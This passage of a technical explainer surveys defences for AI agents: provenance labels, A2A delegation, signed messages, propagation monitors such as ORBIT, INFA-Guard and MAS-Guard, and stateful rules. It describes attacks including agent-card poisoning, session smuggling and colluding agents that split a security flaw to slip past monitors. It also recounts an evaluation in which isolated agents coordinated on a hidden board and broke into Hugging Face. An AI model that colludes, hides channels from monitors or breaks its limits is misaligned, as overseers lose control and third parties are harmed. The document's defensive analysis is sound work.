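The second comparison blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it received and 66% of the authorised ones. But fewer unauthorised calls reached it, so AttriGuard blocked a smaller share of unauthorised calls than authorised ones overall. That overall difference could be chance, since the calls came from only 24 cases, but the test gives no sign that AttriGuard can distinguish the two types.

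This looks much worse than He and colleagues' results, largely because the tests differ. Ahad and colleagues built cases in which an authorised and an unauthorised call are as alike as possible, while an ordinary benchmark contains many attacks unrelated to the user's request. They also let agents complete 14 tasks from existing benchmarks. When the tool results contained a conflicting instruction, AttriGuard reduced the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. They had predicted that the defence would make users lose more of their authorised outcomes when such an instruction was present, but they found the opposite.

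Those runs also show that the effect of a block depends on what the agent does next. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised calls, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. It also blocked nine authorised calls, and the user's intended outcome never occurred in any of those cases. The researchers also found a fault in the version they tested: after certain blocks, the next batch of tool calls ran without the usual check. This affected 18 of 168 sensitive calls, two of which led to the unauthorised outcome. The tests used one fixed conflicting instruction rather than an adaptive attack, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

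The argument also applies to provenance labels, because labelling an account number "untrusted" shows where it came from, not whether the company is willing to use it. But a label system has a separate policy, in which the company can write that account numbers may come from the register but not from emails. Causal attribution has no such policy, so authority has to be inferred from the agent's behaviour, which can be the same whether the number is right or wrong.

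### Labels that are wrong from the start

A label system enforces its policy only as well as its data is labelled. For example, if a clerk pastes the thief's email into the chat, the system gives account 9417 the trusted label of a user's message. Narisetty and colleagues say that every system they surveyed under-specifies how labels are assigned, and they expect deployments to fail at that step.

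According to Microsoft, Agent Framework treats data as trusted and public by default if the developer forgot to label the tool it came from. The opposite default would be safer but would block more legitimate work, and the company has asked developers which they prefer. GitHub's server labels everything from private repositories as trusted. That is reasonable if only employees write there, but if an employee copies a stranger's bug report into a private repository, that text is labeled trusted too.

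A system that only observes tool calls and their results can also lose track of data inside the model. If the agent reads an email and later writes a number, the code can't determine whether the number came from the email. Labelling all later output as untrusted is safe but blocks a lot. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive approach, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. The new answer needs only those messages' labels.

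### Leaks through the agent's choices

Labels follow data from one value to the next, but a secret can also leak through what the agent decides to do. Suppose the accounts agent emails a supplier about early payment only when the company's cash balance is high. Receiving the email then tells the supplier that the balance is high, even if the email doesn't mention it.

The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove for confidentiality, called explicit secrecy, leaves this gap open. Let *g* be the effect of one particular sequence of actions, and let *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ mean that two sets of data differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that:

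if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂)

For any given sequence of actions, the public results don't depend on the secrets. But the secrets may still determine which sequence the agent follows, and an observer can learn about them from that. A stronger property, non-interference, would rule this out. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive, because it would in effect ban every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret.

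CaMeL can also leak information through side channels, which are routes outside the normal outputs. Narisetty and colleagues report that its developers demonstrated two that work. One used indirect dependencies between values. The other used errors that an attacker triggers: if an error occurs only when a secret has a certain value, and the error stops a step that outsiders can observe, they learn something about the secret. The developers also discussed a leak through timing, which their implementation reduces. Such channels matter most for short, valuable secrets and would not help an attacker who wants to send a payment to his own account.

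### Tasks and harms outside the labels

Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a shared file, anyone who can edit the file can add an item without an injection. AttriGuard (He et al.) does not try to stop such cases, because the user has handed the decision to whoever controls the file. It does cover partial delegation. If a user says to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob when it is not, the page may determine which of them gets the email, but an email to Carol still counts as an attack.

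CaMeL handles such tasks by asking the user to approve the action, which brings back the problem of people approving without reading. Narisetty and colleagues consider these tasks the deepest open problem for such defences, because nobody has worked out which of them can be made secure. The accounts office faces one when an honest supplier changes banks, because the new account number has to come from outside and someone has to decide to trust it.

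Checking labels at tool calls also doesn't stop harmful text that leads to no call. An instruction hidden in a document can produce a misleading summary or a biased review of a research paper. In FIDES, an email can tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and the agent will send that summary if the policy allows untrusted text in messages. CaMeL's stated goals exclude such attacks.

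That gap can undermine the approval step. Suppose the harness blocks the payment to account 9417 and asks a clerk to decide. The clerk asks the agent why the number has changed, and the agent, summarising the thief's email, answers that the supplier has moved to a new bank. No tool call has broken a rule, and the clerk may now approve the payment on the thief's word. Microsoft suggests highlighting the source of untrusted data in approval prompts. If the prompt showed that the account number came from an unverified email, the clerk would at least have a reason to phone the supplier.

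## Identity and delegation between agents

A harness can track where data came from only while it handles that data itself. When the accounts agent asks the research agent for a supplier's registered address, the work happens in another system, perhaps at another company, and the answer comes back as a message. Giving another agent a task, along with some authority to carry it out, is called delegation.

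Ordinary code carries out a tool call, but a request to another agent is often a sentence or two of free text that a second language model has to interpret. When an accounts agent asks a research agent to find an address, the research agent chooses how to do it, uses tools that the accounts agent may have no information about, and can delegate part of the job to a third agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is designed to let agents work together without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools.

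Permission rules are harder to apply to requests between agents than to tool calls. Code can compare the account number in a payment with a list, but it can't work out what a second agent will do if an accounts agent asks it to "check whether this supplier is genuine". The accounts agent's harness can inspect only the outgoing message and the reply.

Three questions about a message between agents are easy to confuse:

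- **Who sent it?** The receiver can check this with a token or a cryptographic signature.
- **What may the sender ask for?** The receiver may know exactly who is asking and still have to refuse.
- **Is the content safe to act on?** A genuine sender with the right authority can still pass on false or hostile text.

Two entries in OWASP's (2025) list of ten risks for agentic applications cover identity and delegation between agents. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, summarises one, "insecure inter-agent communication", as a lack of encryption, authentication or "semantic validation", which lets an attacker alter messages, replay old ones or change an agent's goal. The other entry, "identity and privilege abuse", covers authority, including agents that inherit a role or receive wider permissions than anyone intended. OWASP writes that spoofed messages have "misdirected entire clusters"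 of agents. It gives no example there, though it names incidents for some of the other risks.

### An A2A exchange

The accounts agent could get the supplier's address over A2A as follows:

1. Its harness fetches the research agent's card from a standard web address. The card gives the agent's name, a description in free text, its skills with sample requests, the address for sending tasks, and the login scheme it accepts.
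2. The harness obtains a credential separately, for example from the company's login server, and attaches it to every request.
3. The accounts agent sends a message asking for the address. The research agent's server checks the credential and returns a task with an identifier and a state, such as "working".
4. If the research agent needs more information, the task changes to "input required". If it needs a permission that it lacks, the task changes to "authorisation required".
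5. When the task is complete, the server returns an artifact, which holds the result as text, a file or structured data. The harness adds it to the accounts agent's prompt.

The table sorts the specification's main security provisions by the question they address.

| Question | Required | Recommended or optional | Left to implementers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | Encrypt connections in production; authenticate every request | Check the server's certificate; sign cards (optional); verify a signature before trusting a card | Which login scheme to use and which organisations to trust |
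| What may the sender ask for? | Check authorisation on every operation; return only tasks the caller may access | Rotate credentials periodically; be able to revoke them | What each caller may do, how narrow a token is and how long it lasts |
| Is the content safe? | Validate inputs; sanitise user-provided content against injection | Limit message sizes; reject unexpected file types | How to recognise an injection in a message, a reply or a card |

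The specification requires content to be sanitised but doesn't say how, and no known filter does this reliably. It also advises against putting secrets in a card, but its provisions on cards don't otherwise restrict what the descriptions contain.

### Text in agent cards

A model often reads those descriptions. A2A defines a skill only by its name, tags, description and examples. Ghumare points out that matching a task to an agent therefore takes either a model call or a routing table written by the developer. A model call puts text written by the remote agent's owner into the prompt of the agent that is choosing where to send the work.

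LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a small test of this by one of the security company's consultants. He set up four dummy agents, one of them built for currency conversion, and asked a host agent for the value of a pound in dollars. Another agent's card exaggerated its abilities and contained a request to be chosen. The reasoning from the host's model identified the currency agent as the most directly relevant, but the model chose the agent with the exaggerated card. In a real system, that agent would have received the user's data and could have returned a slightly wrong exchange rate.

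A second test redirected data instead of the task. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a simulated hotel booking in which the host agent had a tool for sending web requests. Hostile text in the hotel agent's card led the host to send the customer's name, travel details and payment card to an outside address. The host then delegated the booking as usual, so the customer might not have noticed.

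Both tests show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. LevelBlue reports only one query, and the article on the hotel test gives no success rate and promotes a Keysight testing product. The attacker also needs a card that the host reads, so they have to compromise a listed agent or get a new one listed.

Signed cards prevent a different attack, which Ghumare describes as "shadowing", in which a fake card copies a trusted one and changes only the address where tasks are sent. The provider puts the card into a standard form and signs it with a private key. The client checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the address.

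The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare says more cautiously that signing protects the card's integrity, and that the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Ghumare is right, because a signature may include a link to the public key, so an attacker could sign their own card with a valid signature that links to their own key. A client is safer with a list of keys it already trusts.

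A signature from a trusted key does not make the card's descriptions safe, because hostile text can be signed too. The accounts agent needs only one research agent, so the company can store the research agent's address and key in the harness and keep the card's descriptions out of the prompt. A system that has to choose among hundreds of unfamiliar agents can't avoid the problem as easily.

### Narrowing authority at each step

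An agent should pass on no more authority than it has, and only as much as the task needs. If *A*₀ is what the user may do, *A*₁ what the accounts agent may do for that user, and *A*₂ what it lets the research agent do, then:

*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀

The user may be able to approve new suppliers, while the accounts agent is only allowed to read email, look up suppliers and pay confirmed accounts. The research agent needs none of these rights. It could receive a token that allows it to look up one supplier's registered address, expires after five minutes and can't be passed on. An attacker who hijacked the research agent could use the token for that one lookup, but not to read the inbox or make a payment.

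The research agent may also have rights of its own, such as a login to a paid company database. The rule above does not limit these rights, so the research agent has to check what each caller is allowed to request. Otherwise a hijacked accounts agent could use it as a confused deputy to obtain records that the accounts agent's user is not allowed to read.

A2A does not supply tokens this narrow. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, explains that the usual login flow sets a token's scope when issuing it, without tying that scope to a task's purpose or duration. An agent with a broad credential "authenticates perfectly" but can reach far more than it needs.

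In *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) made similar criticisms before version 1.0 was released. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a holiday. The agent accesses the user's whole calendar, including medical appointments, and gives a booking agent a payment token that is valid for hours or days. They propose tokens that last between 30 seconds and five minutes, with scopes as narrow as paying a specific amount to a specific hotel on a specific date. To avoid constant prompts, the user could approve the flight, hotel and taxi together, and then confirm the payments with the bank. Version 1.0 still leaves token lifetimes and scopes to implementers.

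A short lifetime mainly limits what someone can do with a stolen token. It gives less protection against a hijacked agent, which can do harm within the token's five-minute lifetime. A narrow scope still helps there, because a token for one payment to one hotel can't be used to pay anyone else.

Identity can also get lost along the chain. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, asks whose token reaches the system at the far end. Suppose the research agent queries the company database on behalf of the accounts agent, which is working for a clerk. There are three main options:

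- The agents pass on the clerk's own token. The database can identify the clerk, but every agent in the chain can act as the clerk wherever the token works.
- The research agent uses its own token. The clerk's rights stay protected, but the database can't tell who asked and may return records the clerk may not read.
- A login service issues a new token that names both the clerk and the research agent, and works only for this database and this task.

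The third option is the safest, but every organisation in the chain has to trust the login service. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how Eon, a cloud data company, moved three specialist agents behind A2A. Eon's engineers found that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking, though they would choose it again.

An agent that needs more authority partway through a task can change the task's state to "authorisation required" and explain why. The accounts agent may refuse, negotiate or pass the request up to its user. Ghumare stresses that the change of state grants nothing by itself, and that an agent must not assume a credential given for one interruption covers later messages. The credential should also go directly to the agent that needs it, because every agent in the chain could read a credential sent through the messages.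 The user still has to judge an explanation written by a remote agent, and may approve the request as readily as people approve prompts in Claude Code.

### Signed messages among six agents

Agents can also sign their messages, which lets the receiver check where each one came from. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested this on a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator divides the work among agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The attacker controls some of the content the agents process, such as a document or a tool result, but not the agents themselves.

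Researchers tried 14 types of attack, with 50 versions of each, and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope. Without special defences, attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Each agent then signed its messages and attached a record of the originating agent, the task and any earlier contributors, and receivers quarantined unsigned messages. With these defences, the success rate of these attacks fell to 2.8%.

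Paul and Nandy also tested three other defences:

- **Sanitising at every agent's boundary.** Code checks each message's structure and length, and a small classifier looks for instructions in what should be data.
- **Tool access by role.** A gateway lets each agent use only the tools its role needs, whatever its model writes.
- **Anomaly detection.** A monitor compares messages with a map of which agents normally contact each other.

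The last column of the table is the average over the 14 types of attack, calculated from the other four columns.

| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Manipulated orchestrator | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signing with record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
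| Tool access by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Signing has no effect on attacks that arrive through tool results, which were the most successful kind. Sanitising alone reduced the overall attack success rate more than signing did. Limiting tools by role stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but an attacker could still misuse the tools the role allowed.

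The reported figures are not fully consistent. Paul and Nandy give 4.2% as the overall rate with all four defences, but their category rates average 3.2%. The result for signing is harder to explain. The four types of attack on messages had success rates of 36%, 34%, 28% and 26%. Paul and Nandy argue that signing prevents all but the 28% type, which swamps the receiver with long text. If signing had stopped the other three completely and left that one unchanged, the average would have been 7%, so something else must have contributed to the 2.8%.

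The defences also faced a fairly easy test. Paul and Nandy refined their attacks to get past the instructions in the agents' prompts but did not adapt them to the new defences, and they acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all much older than today's leading models. The paper does not report how many ordinary tasks the system completed with the defences on.

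It reports that signing adds 3 milliseconds per message and sanitising adds 12. These delays total less than a quarter of a second for a job with 15 messages, but the sanitiser's classifier also has a false-positive rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 29% of such jobs would have at least one harmless message flagged.

A signature also doesn't show that a message is new. Someone who copied a signed payment request could send it again, and the signature would still be valid. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07*, a security vendor's guide to the OWASP entry, therefore recommends adding a nonce, a number that the receiver accepts only once.

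### A hijacked agent with a valid signature

Suppose the thief's email hijacks the accounts agent instead of only changing an account number. The agent asks the research agent for the home addresses of the company's directors. Its harness signs whatever the model writes, so the request carries a valid signature, a fresh nonce and an accurate record of origin. The research agent's server correctly identifies the accounts agent as the sender.

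Whether the attack succeeds then depends on what the accounts agent's token authorizes. If it covers only suppliers' registered addresses, ordinary code can refuse the request. If it covers everything the research agent can find, the thief gets the addresses.

A hostile web page could instead hijack the research agent, which then adds to its reply a claim that the supplier has a new bank account. Paul and Nandy include such attacks, in which a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output, among the three types that signing prevents. They argue that injected text cannot forge a signature. That argument holds for a document that imitates a message from the orchestrator, but a hijacked agent doesn't need to forge a signature because it already has a valid one. Their 2.8% is therefore weak evidence that signing protects against a hijacked sender.

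The accounts agent's harness can still reject the new account number, because the research agent has no authority over bank details. The harness could also require replies in fixed fields for street, town and postcode, which leaves little room for instructions. But a false address in the correct fields would pass all these checks, because the research agent did send it and is allowed to supply addresses, and the text contains nothing hostile.

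Paul and Nandy's record of origin lists the agents that contributed, all of them trusted, but omits the web page that misled one of them. If the record included the page, the accounts agent's harness could label the address untrusted and keep it from authorising anything. Eon's engineers reported a similar gap in A2A, which did not carry enough provenance for a second person to check an answer. The protocol allows extensions, and the A2A Protocol specification gives the example of a research agent that can attach its sources, but clients need not use the feature.

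Ordinary code in the research agent's harness would have to write that record, because a hijacked model could leave out the hostile page. If another company runs the harness, the accounts office has to trust that company's code as well as its key. When an address matters, the accounts office can itself look up the supplier in the official company register. If the address turns out to be false, the signed reply at least identifies the agent that gave it, so the accounts office can stop accepting that agent's key.

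## Harmful messages spreading between agents

A hijacked agent can hijack others by passing on harmful instructions in its normal output, which researchers call propagation. If the research agent follows instructions on a hostile web page, its next reply may contain those instructions along with the supplier's address. If the accounts agent follows them too, it may repeat them in its notes or in a message to a third agent. The attacker has to reach only one agent, and every later message comes from a genuine sender with a valid signature.

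Lee and Tiwari showed in *Prompt Infection* (2024) that injected text can copy itself from one language model to the next, much as a computer virus spreads. Most of the agents it reaches never handle the original web page or email. A filter on outside content can therefore catch the text only when it first enters the system, while a filter on messages between agents can catch it each time one agent passes it to another.

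Whether an instruction keeps spreading depends on how many other agents each infected agent infects. Suppose each agent writes to five others and each recipient obeys the instruction 30% of the time. Each infected agent infects 1.5 others on average, so the outbreak grows. A filter that catches half of the messages lowers that number to 0.75, and the outbreak dies out after reaching about four agents on average, including the first. A filter too weak to protect any single agent can therefore still contain the spread if its misses are independent, but they may not be, because text that gets past the filter once will probably get past it again. A single infected agent can also do a lot of harm if it makes payments.

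*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how attacks spread in groups of agents that discussed questions over several rounds. The attacker controlled some of the agents, which argued for wrong answers. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, 36% of agents gave wrong answers after the first round, 50% after the second and 59% after the third. Some of these were probably ordinary mistakes, since the test counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker. Attacks that arrived through tools also spread, from 38% of agents to 68%. But attacks did not always spread. When the agents ran on Qwen3-235B, the share fell from 18% to 14% over the same three rounds.

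### Influence over a conversation

An A2A session can keep a record of earlier messages, which lets a hostile agent influence another gradually over several messages. In 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, named this technique agent session smuggling. The victim agent sends an ordinary request, and the hostile agent sends extra messages in the same session before returning the expected answer. The user usually sees only the final result.

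The researchers built two demonstrations in which a financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for market news. In the first, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, as if to clarify the request, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, list of tools and earlier conversation with the user. In the second, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for.

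A hostile agent can read the victim's replies and adjust its next message, which a hostile document cannot do. The technique relies on agents trusting the agents they work with. Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A, and the technique could affect any protocol that keeps a conversation going. The risk is lower if one administrator controls all the agents. Unit 42 had not observed the attack in real use and reports no success rate, so its demonstrations show only that the attack is possible. The second demonstration also assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had.

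Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for this purpose, recommends asking a person to approve sensitive actions through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a push notification. That could have stopped the share purchase, but probably not the first attack, in which the financial assistant gave away information in ordinary replies and there was no obvious action to approve.

Another recommendation, "context grounding", is for the harness to record the purpose of the user's request and end the session if the other agent's messages drift too far from it. An unrequested purchase is fairly easy to recognise as drift, but a clarifying question is harder to recognise because it is meant to look relevant. The researchers do not report testing either measure against their attacks.

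### Judging a message with or without its history

A guardian agent is a model that reads other agents' messages and tool calls and blocks those that seem harmful. It can judge each message or call alone or together with the sender's earlier output. The earlier output should help it detect gradual influence, since a question about an agent's tools looks more suspicious after five similar questions.

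*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on agents that were fixing separate bugs in the same codebase. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, and the researchers secretly told one of them to add a security flaw as well. A much smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, gave each message and tool call a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and the system blocked any item whose score reached a threshold. One version of the monitor received only the current item, while the other also received everything the same agent had produced so far. The researchers ran 50 attacked tasks and 50 harmless ones in each setting.

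| Monitor | Threshold | Attack success rate | Wrong blocks in harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 0 |
| Current item only | 0.5 | 12% | 27 |
| Current item only | 0.8 | 20% | 10 |
| Current item only | 0.9 | 30% | 3 |
| With sender's history | 0.5 | 12% | 31 |
| With sender's history | 0.8 | 24% | 5 |
| With sender's history | 0.9 | 32% | 4 |

Both versions stopped most of the attacks, and the history made no clear difference. At the lowest threshold, the version without history wrongly blocked something in 14 of the 50 harmless tasks. The agents usually found another way to do the work, so the share of bugs they fixed hardly changed. Retrying may be riskier when the blocked action is a payment, because an agent that looks for another way to pay could bypass a correct block.

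Reading every message also takes time. In a separate test where agents divided software tasks among themselves, the monitor was so slow that the agents took only about 40% of their turns before time ran out. Hagag and colleagues left those results out.

Neither monitor helped when two agents colluded, each adding one half of a security flaw. The attack succeeded in 30% of cases with no monitor, 30% with the monitor that read single items and 34% with the one that read the history. The researchers attribute this to each agent's changes being harmless on their own. That explains why the first monitor failed, but the second read more than single changes. It kept a separate history for each agent, so it never compared the two halves. A monitor that read both agents' work together might have done better, but the experiment did not include one.

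The framework can also simulate instructions that copy themselves between agents, but the published experiments cover only harmful requests from users, agents that were hostile from the start, and collusion. So they don't show whether the history helps against session smuggling or a spreading instruction. The attacks were also static, which Hagag and colleagues say probably makes the defences look more effective than they are.

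### Tracing the spread

Graph-based detectors compare agents with one another. They represent the system as a network, with agents as nodes and the channels between them as edges, and look for harm spreading through those channels.

Zhou and colleagues argue that earlier detectors of this kind overlooked infected agents, which the attacker does not control but has won over. Let *A* be the set of agents that the attacker controls, and let *J*ᵢ(*k*) be 1 if agent *i* resists the attack in round *k* and 0 if it doesn't. Agent *i* is infected in round *k* if:

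*i* ∉ *A*, *J*ᵢ(0) = 1 and *J*ᵢ(*k*) = 0

To test whether infected agents matter, the researchers let the attacker's agents act for one round, then compared a defence that dealt only with those agents with one that also treated the agents they had infected. After three rounds, the success rate under the first defence was 11% higher for attacks through poisoned memory and 30% higher for attacks through tools. Removing the attacker's agents was not enough because the infected agents kept passing on harmful content.

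Their system, INFA-Guard, works as follows:

1. A small model turns each agent's replies and messages into vectors. For each agent, INFA-Guard combines the latest reply, the change since the previous one and the average of all its replies.
2. A graph neural network, which updates its estimate for each agent using data from the agent's neighbours, calculates two probabilities: that the attacker controls the agent, and that the agent is infected.
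3. INFA-Guard checks the result against the network. An infected agent must have at least one neighbour that is hostile or infected, because the harm had to come from somewhere. If a flagged agent has no such neighbour, INFA-Guard either clears it as a false alarm or flags its most suspicious neighbour.
4. It replaces hostile agents with copies of a harmless one, and a language model rewrites the infected agents' replies.

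In the tests with GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard cut the share of agents giving wrong answers after three rounds from 59% to 23%. The share that followed attacks delivered through tools fell from 68% to 2%. It added 7.2% to the agents' input tokens and 9.3% to their output tokens, far less than defences that have a language model review every message. But it must observe at least one round of discussion before it can act, and its developers trained it on artificial attacks in which they knew which agents were hostile.

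*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the harm back to where it entered. Its network has a separate point for each agent in each round, so a path shows who influenced whom and when. A fast scorer picks out suspicious points from the agents' replies. A small language model then explores outwards from each one, reading messages, memory and tool results to decide which neighbouring point to add next or when to stop. A second model judges which of the collected points are harmful. PropGuard treats harmful points with no harmful point before them as the sources, repairs them, and reruns everything that depended on them.

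If a web page misled the research agent in round one and that agent's reply misled the accounts agent in round two, PropGuard would correct the research agent's result and have the accounts agent redo its step. Repair worked better than only removing the harmful parts. When attacks came through tools, a majority of the agents resisted in 96.7% of cases with repair and 86.7% with removal.

Yan and colleagues compared the two systems on GPT-4o-mini agents connected by randomly arranged channels. The table shows the share of agents compromised after three rounds of discussion and the defence's intervention.

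| Attack | No defence | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, common sense | 44.7% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Wrong answers, general knowledge | 44.3% | 17.7% | 12.3% |
| Wrong answers, mathematics | 26.7% | 21.7% | 6.0% |
| Tools | 48.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

PropGuard also had the lowest rate in every test with channels arranged as a chain, tree or star, although its developers trained the exploring model only on random arrangements. It took longer to run than the simpler graph detectors.

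With INFA-Guard, attacks through tools compromised 2.1% of agents in its own developers' tests and 17.7% here, with the same model and number of rounds. The tests differed in other ways, including the share of agents compromised without any defence, which was 67.5% in one and 48.3% in the other. Even so, each system had the best results in the comparison run by its own developers.

Neither paper describes attacks adapted to the detector or gives a false-positive rate with its main results. An attacker who knew that INFA-Guard looks for changes between rounds might try to persuade agents more gradually. Nearly all the tests also measure harm by what agents write, which a system can correct afterwards, unlike an action such as sending money to a thief.

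### Agents that offer only requests and replies

PropGuard needs to read each agent's memory and tool results. The accounts office can provide these for its own agent, but not for a research agent that another company runs.

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between "instrumentable" and "opaque" agents. An instrumentable agent has a harness that lets a guardrail inspect and stop individual steps. An opaque agent, such as an outside service that a company reaches only through A2A, just accepts requests and returns replies.

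| What a guardrail can check | Instrumentable agent | Opaque agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to it and received from it | Yes | Yes |
| Tool results, before its model reads them | Yes | No |
| Tool calls, before they run | Yes | No |

If an agent can be instrumented, MAS-Guard runs up to three checks inside its loop: a text filter on the user's messages, a text filter on tool results, and an action classifier on calls that would change something. A language model separate from the agent's own makes these judgements.

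MAS-Guard checks messages between agents of either kind against a "charter" that the company writes for each agent, covering its role, the formats and topics it may send and receive, and what it is allowed to do. Ordinary code checks the format and whether the sender may contact the receiver, while a language model checks the content. For example, the research agent's charter could allow it to return addresses but never bank details. MAS-Guard can let a message through, add a warning that prompts the agent to reconsider, ask the user, or block it. If the checks give different results, the strictest one applies.

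A charter cannot show whether the research agent has read a hostile page, used a hidden tool or stored an attacker's text in its memory. Kachuee and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that checking the reply can't undo what the agent has already done internally.

On six benchmarks, MAS-Guard cut the overall attack success rate for agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra from 27.1% to 4.8%. The checks inside the agents did most of this, cutting the rate to 7.8% without any charters. But more than half of the attack cases came from benchmarks with only one agent. The results are different for ACIArena, which tests instructions that pass from agent to agent:

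- With no defence, 24.0% of attacks succeeded.
- With only the checks inside the agents, 23.8% succeeded.
- With only the charters, 11.1% succeeded.
- With both, 11.0% succeeded.

Checks on messages therefore provided nearly all the protection against spreading instructions, which is encouraging for a company that depends on outside agents. Most of the benefit came from the model that judged content. Fixed rules about formats and contacts alone reduced the rate only to 22.3%. In one case from another benchmark, a request to prepare a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's records. Its format and route were acceptable, and only the judgement of its content stopped it.

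FIDES, Microsoft's label-based system, did better still on ACIArena, where 1.2% of attacks succeeded, without an unacceptable loss of completed tasks. Kachuee and colleagues suggest this may be because FIDES keeps untrusted data away from the planning model, which is unlikely to pass on an instruction it never receives. But FIDES was much weaker on a benchmark of attacks against single agents, where 39.3% succeeded, compared with 13.2% for MAS-Guard.

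The main results include no false-positive rate or running cost. The researchers measured how many harmless tasks the agents completed, and required at least the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for unguarded agents. MAS-Guard met that minimum overall with all three models tested. The researchers do not describe any attacks adapted to MAS-Guard's checks. A coding agent wrote the charters after reading each benchmark's documentation and some sample tasks, which were separate from the test tasks but of the same kind. A company whose agents do less predictable work may find it harder to write charters that fit.

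### The Hugging Face incident

All of these monitors require developers to know which channels the agents use. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

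OpenAI's own account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), covers an attack on Hugging Face that lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

This was not prompt injection, because no outsider had planted instructions for the agents to find. A filter designed to detect an attacker's text would therefore have targeted the wrong thing. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

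A monitor on the agents' approved interfaces would not have received the messages on the board either. For agents meant to be isolated, a network like INFA-Guard's would show no links between them. INFA-Guard's third step would then be misleading, because it assumes that harm can arrive only from a known neighbour. If an agent were influenced through a hidden channel, the system would find no source of infection and so suspect a false alarm. MAS-Guard explicitly excludes from its scope any channels that bypass its checks.

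Isolation has to come from limits on what the agents can reach, such as files and network connections, and the company has to test those limits separately from the message monitor. Any place where one agent can write and another can read is a possible channel. In Hagag and colleagues' collusion tests, agents left signals for each other in a project's notes. The accounts agent and the research agent would have a similar channel if both could edit the shared folder that holds the supplier register, even if a guardian read every message they sent over A2A.

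## Monitoring whole runs and responding to alarms

A check that examines one tool call at a time can approve every step of a theft. Suppose the accounts agent may edit supplier records, because suppliers move offices and change phone numbers, and may pay up to €5,000 to any account in the register. On Monday it reads the thief's email and changes the supplier's account number to 9417. On Friday, in a new session, a clerk asks it to pay the week's invoices, and it pays €1,840 to account 9417. Both calls pass the check because the agent is allowed to edit supplier records and account 9417 is now in the register.

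### A rule with memory

A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier events and uses it to decide whether to allow the next call. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle. Given its current record *s* and a proposed call *t*, the monitor computes the record that would result, *s*′ = Δ(*s*, *t*), and checks *s*′ against the policy. If *s*′ passes, the call runs and *s*′ becomes the new record. Otherwise the monitor blocks the call, keeps the old record and returns the reason to the agent.

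For the accounts agent, three lines are enough:

```
on      edit_account(supplier)     add supplier to UNCONFIRMED
on      clerk_confirms(supplier)   remove supplier from UNCONFIRMED
forbid  pay(supplier)              when supplier in UNCONFIRMED
```

Monday's edit puts the supplier on the list, so Friday's payment fails. An honest supplier who has changed banks also has to wait until a clerk confirms the change by phone. The rule works only if the monitor receives the edit, the agent can't issue the clerk's confirmation itself, and the list persists between sessions. A monitor at a gateway may not receive the edit.

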